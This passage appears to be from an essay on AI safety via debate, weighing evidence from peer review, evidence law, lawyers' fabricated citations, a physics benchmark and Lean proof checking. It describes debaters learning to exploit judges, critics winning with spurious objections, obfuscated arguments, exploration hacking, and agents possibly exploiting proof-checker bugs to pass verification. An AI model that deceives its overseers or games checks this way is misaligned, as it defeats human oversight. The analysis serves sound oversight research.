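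Reviewers also risk less than debaters by making a bad objection. An author can tell the editor that a reviewer is mistaken, but the reviewer loses nothing. In code review, the person who objected often decides whether the author's answer is good enough. A critic in AI debate should lose its reward if the judge sees that an objection is spurious, so it has a reason to be accurate as well as thorough. But this depends on the judge recognizing spurious objections, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to win with objections that the judge wrongly accepted.

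It can also be hard to tell when an argument has gone on long enough. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for her opinion at several points in a debate. If every new statement still changes her mind near the end, the debate has failed. An editor who sees only one set of reports and one reply cannot know whether another exchange would have changed the decision.

### What courts keep from juries

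O'Keefe's *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* looks at the rules about what a jury may hear. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Courts admit relevant evidence by default, but there are many exceptions. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury, or waste time, substantially outweighs its value. More specific rules limit the use of a person's character to show that he acted in keeping with it, of statements made outside court, and of a witness's criminal record or religion to attack her credibility.

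O'Keefe suggests applying this experience by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues imposed on their critic is a simple rule of this sort. Anyone can enforce a word limit, but Rule 403 requires someone to assess how misleading an argument is. A mediator assessing a very capable debater's arguments would need much of the skill that the judge lacks.

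Some rules of evidence serve purposes other than finding the truth. The attorney–client privilege exists so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers, and the spousal privileges protect marriages. Even the rules that aim at truth may rest on mistaken ideas about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe relies on the law's long experience with high-stakes disputes, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

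This objection weakens his argument but doesn't defeat it. The privileges are exceptions, and courts interpret them narrowly because they obstruct the search for truth. Most of the other exclusions make sense as protection against the ways people misjudge evidence. Researchers could use them as a list of arguments to test on debate judges before banning any.

A comment published with O'Keefe's post raises a different doubt, that evidence law is specialised to questions of guilt and innocence and may not generalise. The federal rules of evidence apply in civil cases too, but juries mostly decide what happened in the past, and an AI debate might be about whether a research plan will work. The rules also would not have kept out the fabricated citations in *Mata* or *Noland*, because they govern the proof of facts, and lawyers argue about the law directly to a judge.

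### Debates between people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed studying debate with people as both debaters and judges, because AI systems could not yet hold a realistic debate. They wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Even if the honest side wins most of the debates in an experiment, a more practised liar might have beaten it. Experts seldom practise constructing consistent falsehoods about their own subject, though Irving and Askell suggest that law, politics and philosophy may be exceptions.

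People can also reveal that they are lying in ways that an AI would not. In one informal game, two debaters argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast.

Irving and Askell also describe informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but letting the judge ask questions is easy, and courts already do it at hearings. Peer reviewers and editors usually communicate with authors only in writing, so a similar misunderstanding could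 last for months.

Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's existing ability. Debate would correct her biases if her ability were above some threshold, but otherwise the debaters would learn to exploit them. They call this only an intuition, and the threshold may differ between questions. The idea fits the later experiment in which the small model Gemma 3 4B became much less accurate after reading debates.

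If the threshold exists, choosing good judges matters. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs who turned out to be unusually good at forecasting world events. To do this, researchers would have to test candidates on questions with known answers. Courts and journals choose experienced people to decide, but can seldom measure how often those people are right, because there is usually no independent answer to check the decision against.

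### Misses as evidence against debate

Irving and Askell would find a failed debate experiment easier to believe than a successful one, because they expect supervision to become harder as AI improves. By the same reasoning, the errors that courts and journals miss might seem strong evidence against debate, since a debate might do no better than the three reviewers and an editor who overlooked a paper by "Firstname Lastname".

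Peer reviewers missed faulty citations mostly because they weren't checking them. Reviewers have little time for reference lists and no reward for reading them. An AI debater has no other work to do, gains by finding a flaw, and can look up 39 references for a few cents. Most of the missed citations are therefore very weak evidence about how well debate would work.

The errors in *Noland* were missed for a different reason, one that could easily arise in a debate. The defendants could win without noticing the invented quotations, just as a debater with one decisive argument has no need to look for others. That is acceptable when the aim is to find out which answer is right, but it is a serious limitation when people intend to use every part of the work, as they do with a computer program or a review article. A developer who wanted a complete list of errors would have to reward the critic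 for each one it found.

Some misses do come from a lack of ability. Many of Braz and colleagues' code reviewers could not find a vulnerability even after a warning, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the major errors. AI debaters may be better at finding such flaws, but a person may still have to understand the objection and decide whether it is valid. Reviewers' detection rates do not measure how well people do this. Michael and colleagues' judges sometimes overlooked a clear argument in a debate, and those misses are the most relevant here.

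The judge's attention is also much harder to guarantee than the debaters'. Even if the debaters check each other's work carefully, a developer that runs far more debates without hiring more judges could end up like the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as the number of changes grew.

### Catches as evidence for debate

Opposing lawyers' successes in catching errors in AI-generated work, as Avianca's lawyers did, seem to support debate. A debater that always has a reason to look for errors should do at least as well as these lawyers at finding the ones that a simple search can expose.

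But Schwartz did not know that *Varghese* was fake, so he did not try to hide it. A debater in training learns from its losses. If opponents regularly expose fabricated citations, it will stop using them, as its developers intend. It may become honest, or it may learn to make errors that opponents cannot find or the judge cannot understand. A high detection rate for accidental errors does not show which will happen.

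Michael and colleagues' experiment with skilled human debaters is better evidence, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats it as a reason to use debate once AI models are strong enough. Competitive debaters are used to arguing for either side, so using them partly addresses Irving and Askell's worry about experts who cannot lie. But the debaters had far less practice at deceiving a particular judge than a model could get in training.

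Reducing the effort required lets the opponent check every citation, but it also lets the producer build an obfuscated argument. Few lawyers have the time to build one deliberately, and a judge would probably lose patience with a brief that contained one.

Courts and journals can provide evidence about good human judgement, one of the requirements that Buhl and colleagues set for debate. They cannot show whether a developer has prevented exploration hacking, because they do not train anyone in the way that makes such hacking possible.

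### Producers who know more than their checkers

Researchers who plant errors in a piece of work know which parts are wrong, but when the producer is more capable than the checker, it can be unclear which of them has made a mistake.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the correct final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

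The researchers had at first marked several more of the AI's answers wrong. When they rechecked them and consulted the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, the AI's answers were all right. If the researchers had trusted their first marking, they would have counted these false alarms as errors caught.

A peer reviewer could easily make the same mistake with an AI-written paper. If her calculation disagrees with the paper's, she will tend to assume that the paper is wrong, and the editor may reject correct work. As AI improves, this assumption becomes less reliable, and the producer's right to answer becomes more important because the checker is more often the one who needs correcting. Debate gives the producer that right, but it only helps if the judge is willing to doubt her first opinion. The physicists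 could redo a calculation with a definite numerical answer, but it would be much harder to show a reviewer that she had misjudged the importance of a result.

The stronger models' remaining errors were also harder to see. Two of the weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four, which an expert would have noticed. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes, such as using initial data from a published paper instead of the data the question specified. A checker who is good at catching a weak producer's errors may therefore miss most of a strong producer's errors, even though there are fewer of them.

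Checkers would also have to know when to accept that a question has no answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can show that the ignorance is justified. Without internet access, Astra wrongly dismissed two of the physics problems as impossible. A reader who did not know the answers might have believed it, but an opponent who could solve the problems would have proved it wrong.

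### Proofs that a computer can check

Irving and colleagues use a mathematical proof thousands of pages long to illustrate how debate could check work that no person could read in full. Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until the judge has only one small inference to assess. The judge might not know what all the words in that inference mean, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may not be able to judge such inferences reliably.

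If a proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematics, a computer can check every inference, so nobody has to argue about them. Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

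By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had already examined that statement. Several proof checkers, some written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Making the argument longer would not help a dishonest producer hide an error, because the computer checks every step equally thoroughly.

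The checking program can also have bugs. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in software, including in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people feared an AI agent would exploit such a bug when it could not find a real proof, although he had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

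Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that its checking method is sound, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still make it accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. This addresses correlated errors by replacing a component that the two checkers would otherwise share.

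People still have to decide whether the computer has checked the right claim. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

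Some statements are far harder to check than these. A proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. An opponent rewarded for finding a wrong definition would be useful here, because they could search those lines, ignore the rest of the proof, and might convince a judge with an example as short as the three zeros.
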